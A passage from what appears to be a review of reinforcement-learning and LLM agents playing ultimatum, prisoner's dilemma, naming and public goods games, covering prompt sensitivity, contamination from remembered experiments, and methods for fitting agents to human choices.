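| Level | Proposer who demands this amount | Responder who accepts up to this demand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.89 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 4.33 |
| 7 | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 4.89 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

A proposer who demands 9 earns barely a third of what a demand of 5 would bring. A responder who refuses demands of 9 and accepts all others loses only 0.11 points a round, about 2%. Proposers therefore learn to avoid extreme demands long before responders learn to accept them. Once extreme demands have become rare, responders have few chances to learn that accepting them earns more than refusing them.

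Roth and Erev simulated 100 pairs with random starting propensities. In one version of the model, actions that become very unlikely disappear. After 100,000 rounds of this version, the most common demand was between 5 and 7 in 60 pairs and was 9 in only five. Another version, in which players occasionally experiment and gradually forget, approached the selfish prediction but took up to a million rounds to do so. The versions behaved similarly for the first several thousand rounds. Roth and Erev argue that experiments should be compared with this early period, since the participants in the four countries played only ten rounds.

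The simulated players' starting propensities were set to match how people in each country first played. Play then diverged between countries in much the same way as it did among real players. The same simple rule produced moderate offers in the ultimatum game but moved quickly to the extreme outcome in the market game, as people did.

But the model begins with people's first-round behaviour and does not explain it. Participants in all four countries most often demanded half before they had learned anything in the experiment, and people in one-shot games refuse low offers without any practice. The results of Falk and colleagues are also hard to explain by learning, because a responder who refuses 8–2 loses 2 points whatever the proposer's alternative was. The learning rule therefore explains how offers change with experience better than it explains why people refuse them.

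### How two Q-learners reach an equal split

Another reason Q-learning agents can reach equal splits is that they learn to refuse a low offer now to get better ones later. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two agents play each other repeatedly, taking turns as proposer. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the pie, and the responder could set its acceptance threshold at any of the same three levels. Each agent had a separate table of values for each role and chose its action based on the previous round's offer and threshold, which made nine possible situations.

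With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agents settled on equal splits about 85% of the time and on offers of 0.3 the rest. Over roughly the first 60,000 rounds, they abandoned combinations that produced no deal or an overgenerous one. After that, the outcome depended mainly on how the proposer reacted when a responder that had been accepting 0.3 tried asking for 0.5. The deal failed in that round, but the proposer often responded by raising its offer to 0.5, and both then had reason to keep the equal split. If the proposer didn't raise its offer, the responder went back to accepting 0.3, and the unequal split became permanent.

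A responder gains from refusing a low offer only if it gives enough weight to future rewards. For a responder that always keeps that role and has discount factor γ (the weight on future rewards), accepting 0.3 in every round is worth 0.3/(1 − γ). Refusing once and then receiving 0.5 in every later round is worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ), so refusing is better when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.9, accepting is worth 3 and refusing is worth 4.5. At γ = 0.1, the values are 0.33 and 0.06, and the agents in the simulation did settle on the low offer. The calculation also fits what happened when the researchers raised the low offer from 0.3 to 0.45. The threshold rose to 0.9, the agents' own γ, and equal splits fell to about half.

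The agents also need a long memory, which in this model means a low learning rate. At a rate of 0.9, each new payoff almost erases what the agent learned before. Refusing an offer then doesn't reliably bring the responder a better one, and play shifts between equal and unequal splits.

These agents had advantages that human participants lack. They played the same partner for about 100 million rounds and could see the exact threshold their partner had set, whereas a human proposer normally learns only whether the responder accepted. In a later survey of such models, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) warn that theorists often assume unlimited memory and learning capacity. A more serious difficulty is that people refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again, when refusing cannot improve any later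 offer. They might be applying a habit from lasting relationships, but the simulation doesn't test this.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing long-run reward is enough to produce fair behaviour. Their simulations support this for agents in lasting partnerships, but do not show that human fairness arises in the same way. Zheng and colleagues say that behavioural experiments are needed to establish whether reinforcement learning reliably explains human behaviour. One such experiment could compare how often people refuse offers when their partners are fixed and when they change. If people refuse mainly to get better offers later from the same partner, refusals should be much rarer when partners change.

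*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, added a reward for equal payoffs. When this reward had moderate weight, proposers offered half nearly every time, while most responders lowered their acceptance threshold to 0.3. The researchers describe these responders as forgiving, but thresholds can be misleading when no one makes a low offer. If every offer is half, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 lead to the same deals.

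### Testing language models on every offer

In 2023, Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai published one of the first ultimatum experiments with LLMs. They had the models simulate people with different names responding to offers. The largest OpenAI model they tested accepted fair offers and refused unfair ones roughly as people do, while the smaller models hardly reacted to the size of the offer. Those models are long out of date, and a model can produce the human pattern without weighing the payoffs.

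Bin Tareaf tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing the payoffs. In one version of SILICA's ultimatum game, a responder who refuses receives 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants only points should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. A responder who applies the usual human cut-off of about 30 will accept offers of 33 or 37, even though refusing earns more.

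These two responders differ only on offers between 30 and 40, since both refuse lower offers and accept higher ones. In the original design, each model played against a copy of itself, and seven of nine models never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same set of offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each. The models played with these offers under both the standard payoffs and a version that gave 40 points for refusing.

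| Change when refusing pays 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Refuses up to 37 and accepts from 40 | R1-7B |
| Boundary moves up | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Boundary moves down | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral-7B (50 to 45) |
| Boundary stays where it was | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma2-9B |
| Boundary appears at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| No clear boundary | Qwen3-8B, Phi3-mini, Llama3.1-8B |

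Bin Tareaf counts only R1-7B, the one reasoning model in the set, as having responded correctly when refusing an offer earned 40 points. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games. Qwen3-8B did worst, accepting even 10 points. Qwen3-32B had no boundary between offers it accepted and refused under the standard payoffs, but when refusing earned 40 points, it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a remembered human boundary.

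Whether only one model counts as correct depends on how strictly one reads the results. Bin Tareaf says that Qwen2.5-7B moved only part of the way, but the model's reported boundary is 40. A responder with that boundary loses nothing, because accepting and refusing an offer of exactly 40 pay the same.

An average rejection rate would hide most of these differences. On this schedule, a responder who wants only points refuses the six offers below 40 and accepts the other three, a rejection rate of 67%. A responder who refuses two thirds of offers at random has the same rate. So does one who accepts 10, 20 and 25 and refuses everything higher, which is almost the reverse of sensible play. The average is even less informative when a model responds only to its own offers, which may not vary. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, always offers its copy 60.

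The share of correct decisions, meaning those that pay better, can also mislead. A model that refuses every offer is correct on at least six of the nine offers (67%), while the median model was correct 61% of the time.

### Would a dislike of inequality also miss 40?

A model could miss the boundary of 40 because it cares about something other than its own points. Inequity aversion makes this possibility precise, but the prediction depends on what the proposer receives after a refusal, which Bin Tareaf does not specify. Suppose it is nothing. Refusing then gives the responder 40 points and a lead of 40, for a utility of 40 − 40β. Accepting an offer of s points, with s below 50, gives s − α(100 − 2s). The responder accepts when

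s ≥ (40(1 − β) + 100α)/(1 + 2α).

The table gives this threshold for several responders, and the thresholds if the proposer instead receives 40 or 60 points after a refusal.

| Responder | Proposer gets 0 | Proposer gets 40 | Proposer gets 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (α = 0, β = 0) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| α = 1, β = 0.25 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 40 |
| α = 1, β = 0.6 | 38.7 | 46.7 | 40 |

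A responder who dislikes inequality can therefore have a cutoff other than 40, usually a higher one. If both players get 40 after a refusal, someone with α = 1 turns down 45 points to avoid being 10 behind. A model whose cutoff isn't 40 has therefore not necessarily ignored the payoffs. Even Qwen3-14B's partial shift toward 40 could reflect a consistent preference. If a refused proposer gets nothing, a responder with α = 0.6 and β = 0.5 would refuse offers up to 25 under the standard payoffs and up to 33 when refusing pays 40, as the model did.

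Qwen3-32B is harder to explain in this way. If α is at least as large as β and β is below one, the threshold stays above 33.3 when the proposer gets nothing, and is at least 40 when the proposer gets 40 or 60. The model accepts 33, just below the lower of these limits, and even a threshold close to that would require a responder who minds being ahead almost as much as losing the money. Anger at the proposer's intentions would not explain the result either, because it should lead to more refusals.

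A little generosity would explain the result, however. A responder that values each of the proposer's points at 0.12 of its own would accept every offer under the standard payoffs, so it would have no boundary. When refusing pays it 40 points and the proposer nothing, it would accept offers of at least (40 − 12)/(1 − 0.12) = 31.8 points. It would refuse 30 and accept 33 and 37, as Qwen3-32B did. The boundary at 30 is therefore consistent with a remembered human threshold but isn't enough to establish that there is one.

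Testing other payoffs for refusing would distinguish between the two explanations. The generous responder's threshold would fall to about 9 if refusing paid 20 points and rise to about 55 if it paid 60, while a remembered boundary would stay near 30 in both cases.

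## Whether results survive changes of wording and remembered experiments

As a responder, Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 points, either because of a remembered human result or because of a little generosity. A similar doubt arises whenever an LLM plays a famous game, because its training text probably includes the experiment and its results, a problem known as contamination. A model that repeats results from its training text can match people in that experiment and still be useless for predicting what they would do in a new one.

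The result may also depend on features of the prompt that should make no difference, such as the order in which the instructions list the options. If a model cooperates 85% of the time with one order and 27% with the other, neither figure measures how cooperative the model is in general.

### Restating the rules and adding to them

Bin Tareaf separated two kinds of change to the prompts in SILICA. A restatement gives the agent the same information in another form, for example by listing the two actions in the opposite order, describing past play in prose instead of a table, or writing the persona (a short description of who the agent is) as bullet points. A change of content gives the agent something new, such as a selfish persona, labels that describe the actions as acting fairly and exploiting, or an instruction to reason step by step. The changes of content also include some that have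 little to do with wording, such as a shorter memory, a larger group and a lower temperature.

Each model played each altered version of a repeated game ten times, for comparison with 30 standard runs. Restatements shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons (11%), and changes of content did so in 56 of 111 (50%). Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run gave the same result, as when a model cooperated in every round under both wordings, so the share of all restatements that shifted behaviour significantly is probably below 11%. But ten runs can easily miss a moderate shift, so an equivalence test would be needed to show that behaviour stayed the same in the 63 restatement comparisons without a significant difference.

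The averages also hide some very large effects.

| Change to the prompt | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement: options in the opposite order | Qwen3-14B | Cooperation falls by 58 points |
| Restatement: options in the opposite order | Llama3.1-8B | Cooperation falls by 40 points |
| Restatement: persona as a table | Phi3-mini | Runs that end with a shared name fall from 90% to 0% |
| Restatement: persona as a table | Qwen2.5-7B | Contributions rise by 21% of the endowment |
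| Content: selfish persona | Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B | Cooperation disappears |
| Content: reason step by step | Qwen3-8B | Cooperation falls by 99 points |

With the two options in the standard order, Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of rounds, far above SILICA's human range of 20–50%. With the order reversed, it cooperated in about 27% and would have counted as matching people.

### Larger models

SILICA's models are all small, and Bin Tareaf warns that the results don't establish how frontier models, the most capable available, behave. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on models from four leading developers. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, 30 times for each version of the prompt. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage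 points. Differences in brackets were not statistically significant.

| What varied | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | (9.0) | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | (2.7) | (13.8) | (1.0) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with a plain version of its persona and in 23.0% with a descriptive version of the same persona. Ye and colleagues treat the two versions as differing only in format, but a description can have connotations that a plain statement lacks, so part of the effect may come from content.

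The same change mattered less when GPT-5.2 played simple programs instead of its copy. Against four programs (tit for tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection), it shifted cooperation by 27 points on average. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive to the change when they played their copies, while DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive. A likely reason for the increase is that two copies both receive the altered persona and react to each other, so one early defection can lead to many more, whereas three of the four programs ignore what the model does. Researchers who test a prompt only against a fixed program may therefore underestimate how much its wording will matter when the agents play one another.

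*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the game's structure the prompt revealed. The benchmark presents AI risks as games played only once, each with a story, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each of the 15 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, played against itself. In the 490 stories that were prisoner's dilemmas, both players cooperated 47% of the time.

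Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories made play more selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken (a similar game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players), the share of choices that gave the best joint result fell by 10.6 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose defection, the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, about 91% of the time.

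People cooperate in about 37% of decisions in laboratory experiments, which resemble the version without a story. On average, these models cooperate more than people when the game is presented as a story, and much less than people when only the payoffs are given. Bare payoffs make a famous game easier both to recognise and to solve, so the drop in cooperation could come from the models remembering the answer or working it out.

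Cobben and colleagues also tested whether the order of options matters in games where two players succeed by choosing the same one. The models succeeded 85% of the time when both players saw the options in the same order. When the order was random, their success rate fell by 10.5 points on average, but by only three to six points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Choosing the first option is a good rule only if both players see the same order, so the smaller drops suggest that these more advanced models rely less on the layout, at least in this kind of game.

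*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) compared three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, across several games. It found that the story surrounding a game influenced all three, though GPT-4's choices depended more on the game's structure.

### What people do when a game changes its name

People are also sensitive to how an experimenter presents a game. In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman and colleagues had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which they called the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others. The rules and payoffs were the same. According to *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, the American students were more than twice as likely to cooperate under the community name. Liberman and colleagues also asked people to predict how individual players would behave from their reputations. These predictions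 failed to separate cooperators from defectors, and the predictors greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

A game's name may affect cooperation by changing what players expect of each other. Someone who wants to cooperate with cooperators is more likely to do so if the name "Community Game" leads them to expect cooperation from their partner. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* notes that Liberman's labels seemed to change players' expectations of their partners. In a later experiment, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues compared the Community Game with a Stock Market Game. The difference in cooperation disappeared when only one of the two players could choose, and also when the players moved one after the other. If the community name simply made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in those versions too.

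Other results from people are less consistent. *Investigating Dishonesty* describes one experiment in which framing had no effect on dictators, who don't have to predict a partner's choice, and another in which presenting the dictator game as a tax had an effect. *accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* found mixed effects of framing in public goods games.

The direction reversed in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), where players moved in sequence and contributed more under the Wall Street name. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs. In the published version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (2024), Cartwright and Drouvelis found that contributions were lowest when the game had the community name and the instructions called the players first and second movers. In that condition, first movers gave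 less and second movers followed their example.

The human study closest to SILICA's moral framing is *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), which labelled the options "I cooperate" and "I cheat" for some participants and "A" and "B" for others. In both of its experiments, people were more likely to pay to punish a defector when the labels were moral.

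People, like LLMs, are therefore sensitive to content, and a model that ignored such labels would be less human. This supports Bin Tareaf's decision to count framing as content. Even when the rules stay the same, a label gives players information if it changes what they expect from each other. Ye and colleagues count framing as representation because the rules don't change.

There is much less reason to think that people are also sensitive to layout. The human experiments above changed names and labels but not the order or format of the same information, so their results can't be compared directly with the 58-point drop. The models in Ye and colleagues' study do seem to react less than Liberman's students to what a game is called, and much more to how the prompt describes the player. Doubling a cooperation rate of 30% adds 30 points, whereas the largest framing effect on the models was 19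 points and the largest effect of persona format was 78. The comparison of framing effects is tentative because the two studies used different frames.

Teo found no overall effect of cooperative or competitive wording on the contributions of Qwen 2.5 models. Competitive wording raised first-round contributions among the smaller models and lowered them among the larger ones, so the opposite reactions were hidden in the average. Teo concludes that only the larger models understood the wording. That is plausible, but the experiments on leadership show that people who understand a competitive name can also contribute more under it.

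Ellingsen's method would help settle how framing works in an LLM. Before asking for a choice, the researcher would tell the model what move its partner has already made. A label should then lose its effect if it works by changing what the model expects its partner to do, but not if it just makes a certain kind of answer more likely.

### Three tests for a remembered experiment

The simplest test for contamination is to ask the model whether it recognises the game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the rules of a published game in which two players earn points by choosing the same word. They asked each model ten times what the game resembled, what to do after a successful round and how play would develop. Most models' answers identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice.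 The models were worse at predicting the final outcome, although many predicted it correctly.

A model may recognise a game without using what it has read about it. Bin Tareaf asked SILICA's models a similar question in a separate session and found that their answers predicted none of their behaviour in the games. A model that fails to name the game may still be contaminated, because text can influence its choices even when it can't identify the source.

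A second test keeps the payoffs and changes the cover story. SILICA has one version with a new story and new labels, and another that also shifts the numbers. Neither result of such a test is decisive. If behaviour stays the same, the model may have recognised the game despite the new story. Barrie and Törnberg expect this to happen often, since the structure of the rules remains visible even if the researcher replaces the words with unfamiliar symbols. If behaviour changes, the framing of the new story may have caused the change.

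Altering the payoffs is more informative because the remembered answer then differs from the profitable one. In SILICA's altered prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. In its altered 11–20 game, the bonus goes to a player who asks for more than the other player, rather than one point less. Its altered ultimatum game was the one that gave responders 40 points for refusing. Bin Tareaf classes a model as following the payoffs if at least 70% of its decisions fit the new incentives, and as following the script if at most 30% do.

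In the altered prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is common in the standard game, but here it only lost the model points. Three of the ten models with enough data showed some defection of this kind.

The overall cooperation rate would have hidden the mistake, which is evident from when Qwen3-32B defected. The model cooperated 100% of the time in nine rounds and 68% in the other, so its average of 96.8% easily passes the 70% threshold.

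This result shows that something the model learned in training overrode the payoffs it was given, but not that the model remembered a particular experiment. Textbooks teach the general rule that players should defect in the last round, and a model that applied the rule without checking the payoffs would behave the same way. Some people might make the same mistake. Barrie and Törnberg point out that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games, which they describe as a human form of data leakage. SILICA's human results all come from the standard games, so we don't know how many people would defect in the last round of the altered one.

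There is much less evidence on whether frontier models repeat what they remember of published experiments than on whether wording changes their choices. Cobben and colleagues included 28 stories in which the players' interests did not conflict, and nearly every model chose the best joint action every time. The leading models therefore don't defect simply because a prompt looks like a game. But these games were one-shot, so they could not test whether a last round triggers a remembered rule, and Ye and colleagues used only the standard payoffs. Neither study repeats SILICA's test of final-round defection.

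Another way to avoid the problem of remembered experiments is to use recent human data. Anwar and Georgalos collected their results between March and June 2026, when GPT-5.2 already existed, so its original training data could not have included them. That data could still have included descriptions of older experiments with similar games.

### The dispute over the naming game

The game Barrie and Törnberg described to their 14 models came from a 2025 *Science Advances* study by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues. Within each population, LLM agents met in random pairs, and each agent chose a name. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt mentioned only one other player, yet whole populations came to use the same name. Flint Ashery and colleagues called this an emergent convention, meaning one that arises from local encounters without central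 direction.

Barrie and Törnberg made two objections. First, after a successful match, the program that ran the game removed all other names from an agent's list. They argued that this made later agreement on the matched name more likely whatever the LLM did. Second, they argued that the models already knew from their training text how such games develop. An agent that reproduces published findings can make the same choices as one that responds to its encounters, so we cannot tell them apart from the outcome alone.

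In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended the rule for removing names as a standard part of the naming game and argued that it doesn't guarantee agreement across a population. Suppose one pair settles on "F" and another on "J". If all four agents keep the name that worked, they will fail to agree whenever members of different pairs meet. A shared name can spread only if some agents later give up a name that has worked.

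When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked the models whether they faced one player or a population, they always answered one player. The models advised Barrie and Törnberg to repeat a successful choice. That strategy suits a game with one partner, but a population could not reach agreement if everyone followed it rigidly. Since the populations did agree, the agents must have been adjusting to what they encountered rather than rigidly following a remembered strategy.

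Flint Ashery and colleagues cite three further results as evidence that the agents were not following a memorised script. Small groups of agents that never changed their choice could overturn an established name, although agents following such a script would have kept it. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents sometimes abandoned an agreed name even without such a group. The names that populations favoured also differed between models, even when individual agents had shown no preference beforehand.

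These points are persuasive about the course of play, because an agent could not have learned from any published experiment which of two arbitrary letters to choose or when to switch. They are less persuasive about the agents' basic tendency to repeat a success, which could well come from training text. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this possibility and consider it harmless, since the prompt makes the same strategy reasonable. So the disagreement is partly about what a result must be independent of to count as emergent.

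The results of Bin Tareaf's naming game don't fit either account neatly. Six models reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the detection rule could apply. In the five models with complete records, the agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf at first took this as a sign that the models were retrieving a convention rather than negotiating one.

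But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, those five models still agreed on the same name as before, but took 75 to 129 interactions. A sixth, Gemma2-9B, slowed from 130 interactions to 250. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. The models shared a preference for a particular label, and the common order had helped them act on it at once. Such a preference comes from training but is not a memory of the naming game. Simple agents with no preferences need about 2,076 interactions, so the LLMs started much closer to agreement.

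The defence of the naming game doesn't extend to most games used to study cooperation. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game with interchangeable names partly because a model can't learn from the literature which name will win. They say that games with a clear best strategy or a well-known human result, such as the ultimatum game, lack this protection. When they informally questioned LLMs about the ultimatum game in early 2024, most replied that they had based their choices on existing research. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the concern is sound because descriptions of the ultimatum game usually include the finding that people refuse low offers.

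They also argue that LLMs can't simply be reproducing the literature, because LLMs often play the prisoner's dilemma differently from people. That difference is evidence against the models copying human results, but they could still be copying other parts of the literature, such as equilibrium proofs, advice to play tit for tat and stories about the value of trust.

### Learning models fitted to human data

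Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder estimated the six parameters of their learning model from recorded choices, and anyone can check which sessions they used. Researchers can therefore test the model on the remaining sessions, knowing that it was not fitted to them. They can rarely do this with an LLM whose training text is secret, because that text may include accounts of the experiments.

The corresponding danger is overfitting, in which a model's parameters capture accidents of one dataset instead of a general pattern. Testing on unseen sessions exposes this, but less reliably when the same sessions are used repeatedly. If a researcher tries 20 models on the same held-out data and reports the best, part of that model's success will be luck. A researcher's knowledge of past behavior can also influence the model's design. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder gave their players a semi-grim rule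 because it already described how people behaved in experiments of this kind. Held-out sessions are therefore a stricter test of the estimated parameters than of the choice of rule.

A model may also fit the data well without identifying the process that produced them. Bin Tareaf cites older research on this problem in simulation, where models with different settings can produce the same output. In the earlier public goods example of imperfect conditional cooperators, contributions fell from 0.50 of the endowment to 0.19 in ten rounds because everyone gave 90% of the previous round's average. A second, large group could also start with everyone giving half, but in each later round a tenth of those still giving realise that it costs them money and stop for good. The average contribution in this group would match the first group's in every round.

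Individual choices would distinguish the conditional cooperators in the first group from the learners in the second, though average contributions could not. By round ten, every member of the first group gives 19% of the endowment, whereas in the second group 39% of players still give half and the rest give nothing. Replacing the other members with computers that always gave half would also separate the two types, because the conditional cooperators would stop reducing their contributions while the learners would keep switching to giving nothing.

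## Adjusting agents to fit human data

When an LLM's choices differ from people's, researchers can change its instructions, the way they obtain its answer, or the model itself to close the gap. But a closer fit to one experiment may not carry over to the next. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) give the example of a dictator game in which people divide $20 and give away between $6 and $9. An LLM told to offer a random amount in that range would reproduce these offers, but the instruction makes no sense with only $5 to divide. An LLM told that it is self-interested but fair might fit the $20 game equally well and also make sensible offers in the $5 game.

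The participants left out of the fitting also divided $20, so both instructions would predict their offers well. Testing on these participants therefore can't distinguish the two instructions, whose predictions differ only when the game changes.

### Mixing instructed types

One of the earliest adjustments was to give different agents different motives. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe an example in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. In a 2023 study, John Horton had versions of GPT-3 play dictator games. Without instructions about motives, the most capable version always chose the option with the largest total payoff. It could follow instructions to be selfish, to maximise the total or to dislike inequality, but weaker versions could not. To reproduce human choices, Horton needed a population in which about 52% of agents were selfish, 32%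 maximised the total and 15% disliked inequality.

Three hypothetical choices show when such a mixture makes a prediction. In each, one player chooses between 5 points for both players and an unequal division. The inequity-averse type always chooses the equal division.

| Unequal option (chooser, other) | Selfish type | Efficiency-minded type | Agents choosing the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1 | Unequal | Equal | 47% |
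| 4, 9 | Equal | Unequal | 67% |
| 6, 8 | Unequal | Unequal | 15% |

The shares must add up to 100%, so a researcher can set only two of them freely. Human choices between 5–5 and 6–1 would determine the selfish share, and choices between 5–5 and 4–9 would determine the efficiency-minded share. The mixture would match both results because it was fitted to them, so only the choice between 5–5 and 6–8 would test it. If 40% of people chose 5–5 there, the mixture would be wrong.

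The shares also depend on the model, because another LLM might interpret "selfish" differently and need different proportions. Horton's figures therefore describe how to correct GPT-3 and are weak evidence about how many people are selfish. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues added random players to a network of LLM agents, which likewise improved the fit without making any LLM decide as a person does.

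### Changing how the answer is obtained

Cera Palatsi and colleagues changed how they obtained each choice rather than using types. Their human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014, who played one-shot games on tablets for lottery tickets. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points each and mutual defection 5. A lone cooperator earned between 0 and 10 points (S), and a lone defector between 5 and 15 (T). This gives 121 games, of which only 25 are prisoner's dilemmas. In some of the others, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does.

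Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, played each game 20 times. The researchers tried four increasingly elaborate ways of getting an answer.

| Method | What happens | Llama's resulting choices |
|---|---|---|
| Simple extraction | The model replies with only A or B | Almost random |
| Double extraction | The model writes a long answer, and Qwen picks out the choice | More cooperation where cooperating always pays |
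| Multi-step extraction | The prompt also tells the model to group the outcomes by its own choice and compare them | High cooperation when S is at least T, low when T is above 10 |
| Logical verifier | Qwen also rejects answers with faulty arithmetic or logic, and the model tries again | Close to the human pattern |

The next table gives the results with the verifier, including the mean squared difference from people's cooperation rates across the games.

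| Player | Average cooperation | Squared difference from people | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | – | – |
| Llama | 0.402 | 0.031 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | 0.568 | 0.065 | 0.79 |
| Mistral | 0.722 | 0.091 | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.096 | 0.78 |

Llama's cooperation rate in a game typically differed from people's by about 18 percentage points (the square root of 0.031). The Nash equilibrium typically differed by 31 points, even though its average cooperation rate is the closest to people's. Qwen's average is almost as close as Llama's, but its choices followed the Nash equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93.

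Cera Palatsi and colleagues chose the versions of the multi-step prompt and the verifier that produced the most cooperation in the 21 games where S is at least T, since cooperating is the only sensible choice there. They did not use the human data directly, but people also cooperate a lot in these games, so this choice moved the models towards the human pattern. The reported difference covers all 121 games, although the other 100 are a fairer test. The verifier also removed many of the models' mistakes, while any mistakes that people made stayed in the human data.

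A simple mixture of human types provides a useful comparison. The researchers who ran the Barcelona experiment sorted the participants into five groups:

- optimists (20%), who cooperate if T is below 10
- pessimists (21%), who cooperate if S is above 5
- envious players (30%), who cooperate if S is at least T
- trustful players (17%), who always cooperate
- players with no consistent rule (12%)

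If the last group cooperates half the time, these rules imply the following cooperation rates.

| Game | Implied cooperation |
|---|---|
| T above 10, S below 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 23% |
| T below 10, S below 5 | 43% |
| T above 10, S above 5 | 44% |
| T below 10, S above 5 but less than T | 64% |
| T below 10, S above 5 and at least T | 94% |

Averaged over the 121 games, the rules imply a cooperation rate of 47%, which is closer to people's 48% than the rate of any of the three models. The rules have an advantage because the researchers derived them from the same participants. Even so, an LLM meant to replace those participants should be compared with a few such rules as well as with the Nash equilibrium, which people are known not to follow.

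### Why Llama looks human in one study and not in another

In SILICA, the same Llama model cooperated in 94% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, far above the human range of 20–50%. The model's rate was higher than its 40% in the Barcelona games partly because the 40% is an average over many kinds of game, each played once, while SILICA's agents played one kind of game for ten rounds. Cera Palatsi and colleagues noticed that models tended to cooperate in the hope of influencing later rounds, so they stressed in the prompt that there was only one round.

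The procedures also differ. Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in a fixed order, and reversing that order lowered Llama's cooperation by 40 points. Cera Palatsi and colleagues assigned the labels A and B at random, which averages out any preference for one label. In the standard version of SILICA, agents chose without step-by-step reasoning, and Llama's one-word answers in the Barcelona games were nearly random.

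Qwen2.5 7B's behavior differed even more between the two studies. It cooperated in every round of SILICA's prisoner's dilemma but played close to the Nash equilibrium in the Barcelona games, where the equilibrium of every prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Neither study varied the number of rounds, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from repetition and how much from the prompts.

### Describing individuals

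Another common method is to tell the LLM about the person it should imitate. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. They added short interviews giving a participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any diagnoses and questionnaire results. The interviews barely changed how well that person's choices were predicted (effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations), though such details may still make a simulated population look more realistic.

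Descriptions of how people have behaved seem to be more useful, at least for predicting groups. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one LLM wrote a profile of a participant from the record of their choices and messages, scoring behavioural features from 0 to 10 and quoting the evidence for each score. A second LLM then played the game with one of these profiles in its prompt. A profile might include a score of 8 for withdrawing after others behave badly, with the evidence that the participant gave 20, 20 and 18 points and then 4 after two group members gave nothing.

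The researchers applied the method to public goods games, three-player bargaining over chips, and many variants of the 11–20 game, in which players request amounts of money. For each family of games, they selected the most useful features on one set of experiments, then tested them on different participants playing under different rules, which is what "out-of-distribution" means in the title. The experiments became public after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the results.

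The score measures how closely the simulated distribution of outcomes matches the human one. If D is the average Wasserstein distance from the human results,

score = 100 × (D of an uninformed simulation − D)/(D of an uninformed simulation − D of another human sample).

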